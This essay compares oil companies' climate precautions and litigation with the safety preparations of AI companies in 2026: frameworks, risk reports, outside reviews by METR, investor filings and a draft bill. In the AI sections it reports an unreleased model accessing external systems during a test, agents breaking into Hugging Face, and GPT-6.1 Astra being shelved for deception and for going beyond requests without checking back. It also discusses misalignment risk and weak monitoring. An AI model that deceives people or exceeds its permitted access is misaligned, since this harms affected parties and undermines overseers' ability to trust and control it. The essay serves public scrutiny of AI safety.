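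Another document is a memo by Frank Sprow of Exxon's corporate research department. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026), a Society of Environmental Journalists page with the opening of an Inside Climate News article, dates it to a few weeks before the United Nations voted to set up the IPCC in 1988. Sprow warned of "substantial negative impacts" if a worldwide consensus emerged that action was needed. His warning about a political consensus shows a motive for opposing one, but a manager who thought the science was wrong would have had the same motive.

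The strongest new evidence concerns Exxon Mobil's publicity for algae fuel rather than platforms or ice. In August 2025, Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the company's former algae fuel programme, testified under oath about a 2018 press release that presented algae as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. He said that all its clauses were "patently false" and that he had told the company so. He called the project a "dead end". According to an internal memo, the publicity was meant to make consumers believe that Exxon Mobil was committed to helping solve climate change.

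This evidence comes much closer to supporting a charge of insincerity than any design document does. An expert the company had hired to work on the subject testified that he told it a particular statement was wrong. On Hormio's account of group belief, his conclusion would count as the company's. But the executives may have sincerely disagreed with him, and his testimony concerns what the company thought about algae, not what Exxon or Mobil thought about warming in the 1990s.

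In April 2025 the judge also ordered the consultancy McKinsey to give the state a draft presentation and interview notes from its work for Exxon Mobil, which included an assessment of corporate risks in 2017. Exxon Mobil had argued that lawyer-client privilege protected the documents. Notes of what the company's lawyers said about its risks could be better evidence of belief than a safety margin, but they would show what the lawyers thought in recent years, not what designers thought in 1996.

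Exxon Mobil asked the state for documents that it thought would show investors and consumers were generally aware of climate risks. The argument that they already knew is awkward for a company that inherited Mobil's advertisement telling readers that nobody knew what role greenhouse gases might play. It is more reasonable for recent statements, made when far more people had heard of the risks.

### Two carbon prices in New York

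In 2018 New York's attorney general sued Exxon Mobil under the state's securities laws. The case went to a full trial in October and November 2019, in which Justice Barry Ostrager, sitting without a jury, considered whether the company's internal climate planning matched its public description of that planning.

According to Insurance Journal (2020), New York claimed that Exxon Mobil used its published carbon cost to seem more prudent about climate risk than it was. The state argued that the company had prepared too little, which is almost the reverse of the criticism of the Sable platforms, that the companies prepared for a danger they denied.

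The dispute concerned two figures. The first was a "proxy cost of carbon", which the company used to forecast how future climate policies would reduce global demand for oil and gas. It combined the effects of taxes, fuel standards and other rules, and in developed countries it reached $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide, so $80 a ton is equivalent to adding $34 to the price of a barrel for the person who burns it.

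Exxon Mobil used the other figure, its greenhouse gas cost, in the budgets of individual projects. This was an estimate of what a government might charge the company for gases from its own wells and plants. Until mid-2014, its internal guidance for developed countries set this cost at $40 a ton in 2030. A hypothetical plant emitting a million tons a year would be charged $40 million annually at that rate, compared with $60 million at the public figure of $60 a ton.

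The state argued that the company had led investors to think it was applying the higher figure to its projects. It also argued that planners had sometimes used neither figure, and that for oil sands in Alberta, Canada, they had assumed the existing carbon charge would continue, which made the projects look cheaper. Legal Newsline's *While New York goes to trial, Massachusetts AG finally sues ExxonMobil* quotes the company's lawyer telling the court that the accusations were "false, twisted and not connected to reality".

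Ostrager ruled for Exxon Mobil in December 2019. He found that the two costs served different purposes and that the company's public reports had not misled reasonable investors about them. The company had said that its businesses included greenhouse gas costs "where appropriate", which allowed it to use the existing charge in Alberta. He doubted that investors would base decisions on assumed costs 20 or 30 years away for projects nobody had yet identified. He also rejected the state's expert evidence that the alleged deception had inflated the share price.

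The company's position makes sense as planning. A firm can expect strict policies to cut world demand for oil and still expect Alberta to charge its plants a modest amount for carbon, because different governments make those decisions. Bratman's point about acceptance also applies, since the planners accepted different premises for different calculations. But both figures were carbon costs in dollars per ton, so an investor could easily have confused them. It is fair to criticise the company for explaining them poorly, even if that did not amount to fraud.

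The ruling did not address the older dispute. Ostrager wrote that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" and that he did not intend to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. He was not judging the advertisements of the 1990s, and he did not have to decide what Exxon's managers believed about warming. By the end of the trial, the state had dropped the claim that required it to prove an intent to deceive. The decision doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, where the complaint includes a similar allegation about carbon costs.

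### The terminals nobody raised

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group in New England, has accused the oil companies of failing to prepare. It sued Exxon Mobil in 2016 over a fuel terminal in Everett, near Boston, and sued Shell over terminals in Providence, Rhode Island, in 2017 and New Haven, Connecticut, in 2021. The group argues that the companies knew storms and rising seas could wash oil and chemicals into nearby water and neighbourhoods, but did not protect the sites.

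These are federal cases under water pollution and hazardous waste laws. Under the Clean Water Act, a terminal's owner needs a permit and must follow good engineering practice to keep pollutants out of the water. The foundation uses the companies' climate research to show that they knew of the danger. But a terminal could breach its permit even if its managers sincerely thought the forecasts were wrong.

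In 2017 the judge in the Everett case dismissed the claims about the distant future, including sea levels in 2050 and 2100, but allowed those about storms that could strike much sooner. He paused the case in 2020 to wait for a new permit, and an appeals court ended the pause the following year. Exxon Mobil later closed the terminal and sold the land, and the two sides settled. In Providence, a judge refused in 2020 to dismiss most of the claims. Neither Shell case had reached a verdict by the end of 2024.

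San Mateo describes companies that acted on what they knew, while the plaintiffs in these suits describe companies that did not. They can both be right about particular sites. Designers can raise a new platform by a metre fairly cheaply, whereas the owner of an old terminal has to strengthen tanks and build walls around a working site.

Whether a company prepares also depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose a flood wall costs $30 million and a spill would cost the owner $50 million and its neighbours $250 million. An owner who counts only its own loss would build the wall if it thought a spill more than 60% likely. If it counted everyone's loss, the threshold would be 10%. A company bears much of the loss when its platform fails, but the loss from a spill in a city falls largely on other people. A company that raises its platform but leaves its terminal exposed may therefore hold the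 same view of the climate in both places.

This explanation is unflattering to the companies, but it means we can't infer from the exposed terminals that they disbelieved the forecasts, or from the platforms that they had a general policy of acting on them.

### When later safety measures stay out of court

US law limits one kind of inference from precautions. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when a precaution taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. If a railway installs a gate after a collision at a crossing, the injured driver can't present the gate as proof that the railway had been careless. The driver may use it for another purpose, such as showing that a gate was feasible if the railway denies it.

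The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for excluding evidence of repairs. The first was that a repair is not really an admission, because a careful company may also install a gate after a pure accident. The same difficulty arises in inferring belief from a deck's height. The committee thought the first reason was not enough by itself, since the inference might still be correct. Its more important reason was that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

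A design allowance would usually fall outside the rule. A 1997 amendment made clear that the rule does not cover measures taken before the event that caused the injury, and Mobil's consortium wrote the Sable allowance into its plans before most of the damage for which cities and counties are now suing. The rule also requires that the measure would have reduced the plaintiff's injury. The companies might argue that the harm had already begun because the sea had been rising for a century, but a higher deck off Nova Scotia would still not have protected Boulder from flooding. The rule is more likely to matter if a plaintiff cites an oil company's later warnings about climate change as proof that it should have warned people earlier.

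Rule 407 also applies only in federal courts. Most of the climate-damage suits are in state courts, which have their own, often similar, rules. If Shell built a flood wall at a terminal after a spill, however, the rule could apply directly, and people suing in federal court over that spill could not use the wall to prove negligence.

A design allowance can be admissible without being strong evidence. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable, so a likelihood ratio of 1.12 is enough. But a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A company could reasonably argue for exclusion on that ground if a plaintiff offered an inexpensive allowance as proof of what the company secretly believed.

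The policy behind Rule 407 applies to design allowances even though the rule doesn't cover them. In the earlier example, a $15 million addition would prevent $300 million of damage, and the firm puts the risk at 10%. The addition therefore saves $30 million on average, a net gain of $15 million. If writing down the reason for it raised the firm's chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, that would cost $20 million on average, and the addition would no longer be worth buying. The firm's cheapest response would be to raise the deck anyway and leave the reason out of the specification.

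## How AI companies prepare for harm from their own systems

An oil company could raise a platform's deck without giving the reason in the specification. The leading AI companies, by contrast, generally publish long documents about the harm their own systems might cause and the precautions they take against it. The three leading companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They prepare for people who might use a model (the trained system itself) to build a biological weapon, and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

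Most of these measures have no published price, so the table gives their scale instead.

| Measure | Date | Disclosed scale | Does the law require it? | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework for legal compliance | May 2026 | None | Yes | Announced |
| Anthropic's risk report | August 2026 | 186 pages | In part | Announced, with redactions |
| OpenAI's pause in training | August 2026 | Largest planned run of its type | No | Announced |
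| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | One model, due in October | Not directly | Press report, then confirmed |
| Assessors inside Anthropic | October 2026 | Six people | No | Announced |
| Anthropic's warnings to investors | October 2026 | 93 pages | Yes | Public filing |
| Limits on cryptographic findings | December 2026 | None | Apparently not | Press report, then joint statement |

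### Safety frameworks and the laws behind them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all safety frameworks, policies that tie a company's precautions to what its models can do. Each company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It then tests new models, and if one reaches the threshold, the company should put the safeguards in place before going further.

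Companies sometimes act before a test gives a clear answer. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose that much risk, and so was adding layers of protection. This is acceptance in Bratman's sense, since OpenAI can plan on the assumption without believing it is true of any particular model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and use outside assessors. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and they may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies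 of this size.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Companies that sign agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

OpenAI has two documents, which helps separate what the law requires from what the company chose. OpenAI (2026) published the first, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. In it, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. California's act uses nearly the same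 figures, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI itself considers serious.

The other document is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in 2023, before either law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. An observer can most reasonably treat those extra practices as the company's own choice.

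Companies can change their voluntary thresholds, however. Anthropic changed two between its first and second full risk reports, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

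Companies can have good technical reasons for changing their thresholds. Models now score so highly on some of Anthropic's best tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish between them, so a threshold based on those scores would be useless. Still, a company's promise is weaker if it can change a threshold as its models approach it.

### Guarded weights and withheld findings

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards, so the frameworks and Anthropic's risk report cover security against theft. But a company that considered its model harmless would guard the weights too, because they are its most valuable trade secret. This precaution therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is almost no evidence that the company believes its model is dangerous.

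Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back research findings. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The companies wrote on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public.

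By withholding the findings, the companies gave up the prestige that publishing them would have brought. But the agency had also intervened, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was the companies' own idea.

### A paused training run and a shelved model

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. eWeek reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and that the company was tightening its research systems' permissions and network access. In November, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times.

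The pause followed an accident, like the railway's gate in the discussion of Rule 407, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI thought after the test than of what it thought before. Delaying the largest run of its kind probably cost a lot, but OpenAI gave no figure.

A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

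Shelving a model costs a company revenue and lets competitors catch up, so this was a more expensive precaution than publishing a document. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap in its range was short. The law played at most an indirect part, since SB 53 doesn't set a standard for releasing models but would have penalised OpenAI for breaking its own published framework.

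### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own estimate of how dangerous its models are. It released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own policy. They put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

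In its second full report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic also raised its estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months. It kept its estimate for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Anthropic would not have volunteered most of this if it had wanted only to reassure people.

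Anthropic gives several separate reasons for calling the risk "low". It argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If milder or occasional misalignment exists, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophic harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as abilities changing suddenly as models grow, or models recognising tests more often than its researchers think. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is an odd choice because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

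### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published an outside review of the misalignment estimate on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

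The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could compare two accounts by the same company but could not inspect the precautions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

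METR had begun to examine the companies from inside in February and March, in a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Anthropic went much further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Akinai (2026) adds that the METR staff can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team and that the company gave them hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

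OpenAI made similar but more limited agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires companies to give assessors this kind of access.

Critics doubt that such assessors can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks,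 although banks cannot remove those supervisors.

METR's next publications give some idea of how valuable the access is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An assessor that was merely friendly to the company would have had little reason to publish that second judgment.

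The same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety motive, but a company protecting its trade secrets would write the same thing. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

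Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research did become public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of its doubt. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

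### Insurance and warnings to investors

Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn in the same year. A fault in one widely used AI model could harm many people at once, which makes it much harder to insure. When Anthropic applied to sell shares on the stock market in October 2026, it warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning identified a gap in Anthropic's protection without describing a way to fill it.

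Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for many incidents at the $1 billion level that California calls catastrophic. But the company had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so the cash is not a reserve for accidents.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while the rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Among other dangers, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Nolan (2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

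US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and their lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. A shareholder who loses money can sue over a risk the company left out, but would struggle to sue over one it described. Disclosing a risk is therefore weak evidence that a company believes in it, and the length of the risk section is weaker evidence still. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a chart that puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the second longest, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a threat to civilisation.

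The filing's wording is more informative, and readers disagree about it. Nolan and Mills found the warnings extraordinary. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment as an ordinary business problem. Some Anthropic employees have been blunter. A month and a half before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described an Anthropic researcher who had resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. That is a much stronger claim than saying that something "could" happen, though it is one employee's estimate and not the company's.

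### What the companies say in public

The companies' public statements about the danger mostly match their preparations. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

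OpenAI wants common international standards, including ones for deciding when and how to slow or stop development. It also plans to build voluntary standards with other companies, with or without government support. Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the whole industry to slow down and proposed embedded assessors to verify that companies did so.

Anthropic committed to the assessors at once. But as Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company told investors that it won't slow down unless the others do, and that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. Critics can fairly find this alarming, because Anthropic ranks such self-improvement among its main fears. Still, a company can hold this position without contradiction, just as an oil producer can sincerely support a carbon tax on everyone without offering to pay it alone.

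### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's private requests to legislators may be a better guide to its priorities than its essays. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which are the same dangers the company has warned about publicly.

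The dispute is about how the government would suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

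Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies, as long as it didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

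Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, and Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than existing law does. The draft was particularly awkward because Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

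The draft had some stronger provisions, too. Hashim, one of its harshest critics, preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on AI company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Mowshowitz, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid of rules being enforced against it than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The text fits that explanation well. But a company might also want the courts involved because it believes both that AI could kill millions of people and that officials would abuse a power to ban models. The draft shows how Anthropic balanced those two fears, but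 it shows less clearly how strong either one was.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told the critics that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

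It is also unclear how far the draft represented Anthropic's position. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that when the draft leaked, a spokesperson said it represented the company's published proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei, the chief executive, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task. If he is right, the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff wanted than of what he wanted.

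## Whether AI companies' preparations can be read in the same way

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, a New York Assembly member complained that tech companies had a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that AI labs have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business has become very lucrative. Critics more often accuse AI companies of describing a terrible danger and doing too little about it than of preparing for a danger they played down in public, which is the accusation against the oil companies.

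### Who has compared the two industries

Most published comparisons concern what companies say, and few consider their precautions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed an old method. He describes how American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of directly disputing the findings about smoking. Most businesses in that position, he writes, went on to spread doubt about unwelcome science, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks.

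If he is right, AI leaders' warnings are weak evidence of what they believe, just as Mobil's advertisements were. But some of the warnings predate the business. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded the company, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He may already have had such a company in mind, and fear of dangerous AI later helped OpenAI attract staff and donors. Still, a warning creates legal risk because plaintiffs can quote it in court, as they now do with this one.

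In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), their lawyers list the executives' warnings and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm. San Mateo's lawyers had to infer what Exxon and Shell thought from their platforms and patents, but these lawyers can rely on what the defendants have said.

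It isn't always clear what the defendants meant, though. The lawyers write that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Nolan puts Amodei's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. These are different forecasts, because the future could go very badly without everyone dying.

Other plaintiffs rely on evidence from insiders. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a litigant in Hawaii cites internal documents and former safety researchers' statements to argue that OpenAI put commercial interests before safety. Former researchers know more about the company than outsiders do, but those who speak out may be more worried than the colleagues who stayed.

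Since 2023, some people who worry about AI have compared AI companies with Exxon Mobil, using a thought experiment in which Exxon Mobil publishes an admirable statement on climate change and promises great care once the danger becomes serious, but keeps drilling. AI companies can reply, as an oil producer might, that if they stopped, customers would buy from someone else. The critics answer that ChatGPT's success drew billions of dollars into AI research, so a leading company affects how fast its rivals move.

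*Climate, Exxon, AI and the Law* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that the American Petroleum Institute and the largest oil companies ran a task force from 1979 to 1983 to monitor and share climate research, so other companies besides Exxon learned of the risk early. Journalists took decades to establish this, whereas AI companies publish their own reports of dangerous behaviour by their models.

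### Three measures put to the same questions

The table applies the questions for judging an oil company's precautions to two measures from the previous section and to Anthropic's dispute with the US military.

| Question | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | METR staff work inside Anthropic | Anthropic limits military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How costly? | Lost sales, amount unknown | Modest, plus the risk of bad findings | Federal business |
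| Who required it? | Nobody directly | Nobody | Nobody; the government wanted the opposite |
| Secret or open? | Press report, then confirmed | Announced | Open |
| What else explains it? | Customers dislike deception | Investors and regulators like outside checks | Moral objections, reputation |

The dispute with the military has probably hurt Anthropic the most. According to Nolan, the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

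Legal compliance cannot explain this refusal. But to infer belief from it, we need to know how much Anthropic expected to lose by refusing, and it may not have expected such a severe response. The refusal also shows little about whether Anthropic fears misalignment, because it concerns what people might do with AI. A company that thought its models were perfectly obedient could still object to using them to watch a whole population.

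Anthropic may have had a commercial reason for its arrangement with METR, which it announced 11 days before filing to sell shares, when outside scrutiny might reassure investors. It may also have wanted the assessors because it doubted that its own staff would notice every problem. That motive, like Exxon's spending on climate research, would suggest uncertainty more than conviction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies that fear a catastrophe would shelve a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, and that 60% of companies worried only about customers would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an observer who first put the chance that OpenAI feared a catastrophe at one in three would raise it to 43%. In the earlier example, buying the cheap deck addition raised the same starting figure only to 36%.

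### When the precautions look too small

If Amodei really puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, it is reasonable to ask why Anthropic doesn't do much more to prevent it. The threshold rule can help here, with one change. A higher deck could prevent all of the damage, but an AI company's precaution usually removes only part of a risk. If it removes a fraction f, then with p, D and C as before (the probability, the loss and the precaution's cost), it is worth buying if

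C < f × p × D.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or $5.6 billion a month. Suppose that delaying a new model by a month for more testing would cost Anthropic a tenth of a month's revenue, $560 million, and that a catastrophe would cost its owners $1 trillion. These two costs are invented for illustration. If the owners put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, the delay is worth its cost if it removes more than 0.56% of that risk. If they put the risk at 25%, the high end, the delay has to remove more than 0.22% of it.

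The result is very different if the company counts everyone's losses. Valuing eight billion lives at only $100,000 each makes the loss $800 trillion. At a 10% risk of that loss, the delay would be worth its cost if it removed just one part in 140,000 of the risk. Almost any useful month of testing should achieve that.

A company that states a 10% risk and still doesn't delay may not believe its own figure, or it may count only its own losses. It may also think that a delay would achieve nothing because its rivals would carry on. In that case f is zero, or negative if the rivals are more careless. Anthropic's position is close to this. It has long argued that careful developers should be among the leaders, and Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it won't slow down alone.

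That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it does imply that the company should slow down if its rivals verifiably do, and that it should already spend generously on precautions that wouldn't make it lose its lead. Its filing gives some reason to doubt that it spends this way. EconoTimes reports a warning to investors that extra safety testing could affect the company's competitive position. Mills quotes another warning, that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Both warnings suggest where Anthropic might be tempted to refuse to fund a test, though neither shows that it has done so.

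In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman personally, accusing them of pursuing profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". According to TokenFeed, a site that summarises technology news, the state alleges that OpenAI devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%. OpenAI made that promise in 2023 about the computing power it had secured by then, so it did not promise 20% of today's much larger total.

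Even if the allegation is accurate, it is better evidence of a broken promise than of disbelief. A company could think a catastrophe is likely and still think more computing power would do little to prevent it. But it should then explain to the public why it promised the 20%.

### Whose losses the precautions prevent

Shell planned its higher deck to protect its own platform. Many of the measures AI companies take mainly protect other people, as a flood wall around a fuel terminal does, and a company loses money from those people's injuries only through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The measure alone doesn't show whether the company took it because it thinks the harm is likely, because it cares about the victims, or because it expects to be made to pay.

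Documents written for investors concern the company's own losses, so they can't settle whether AI companies' preparations can be read in the same way. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

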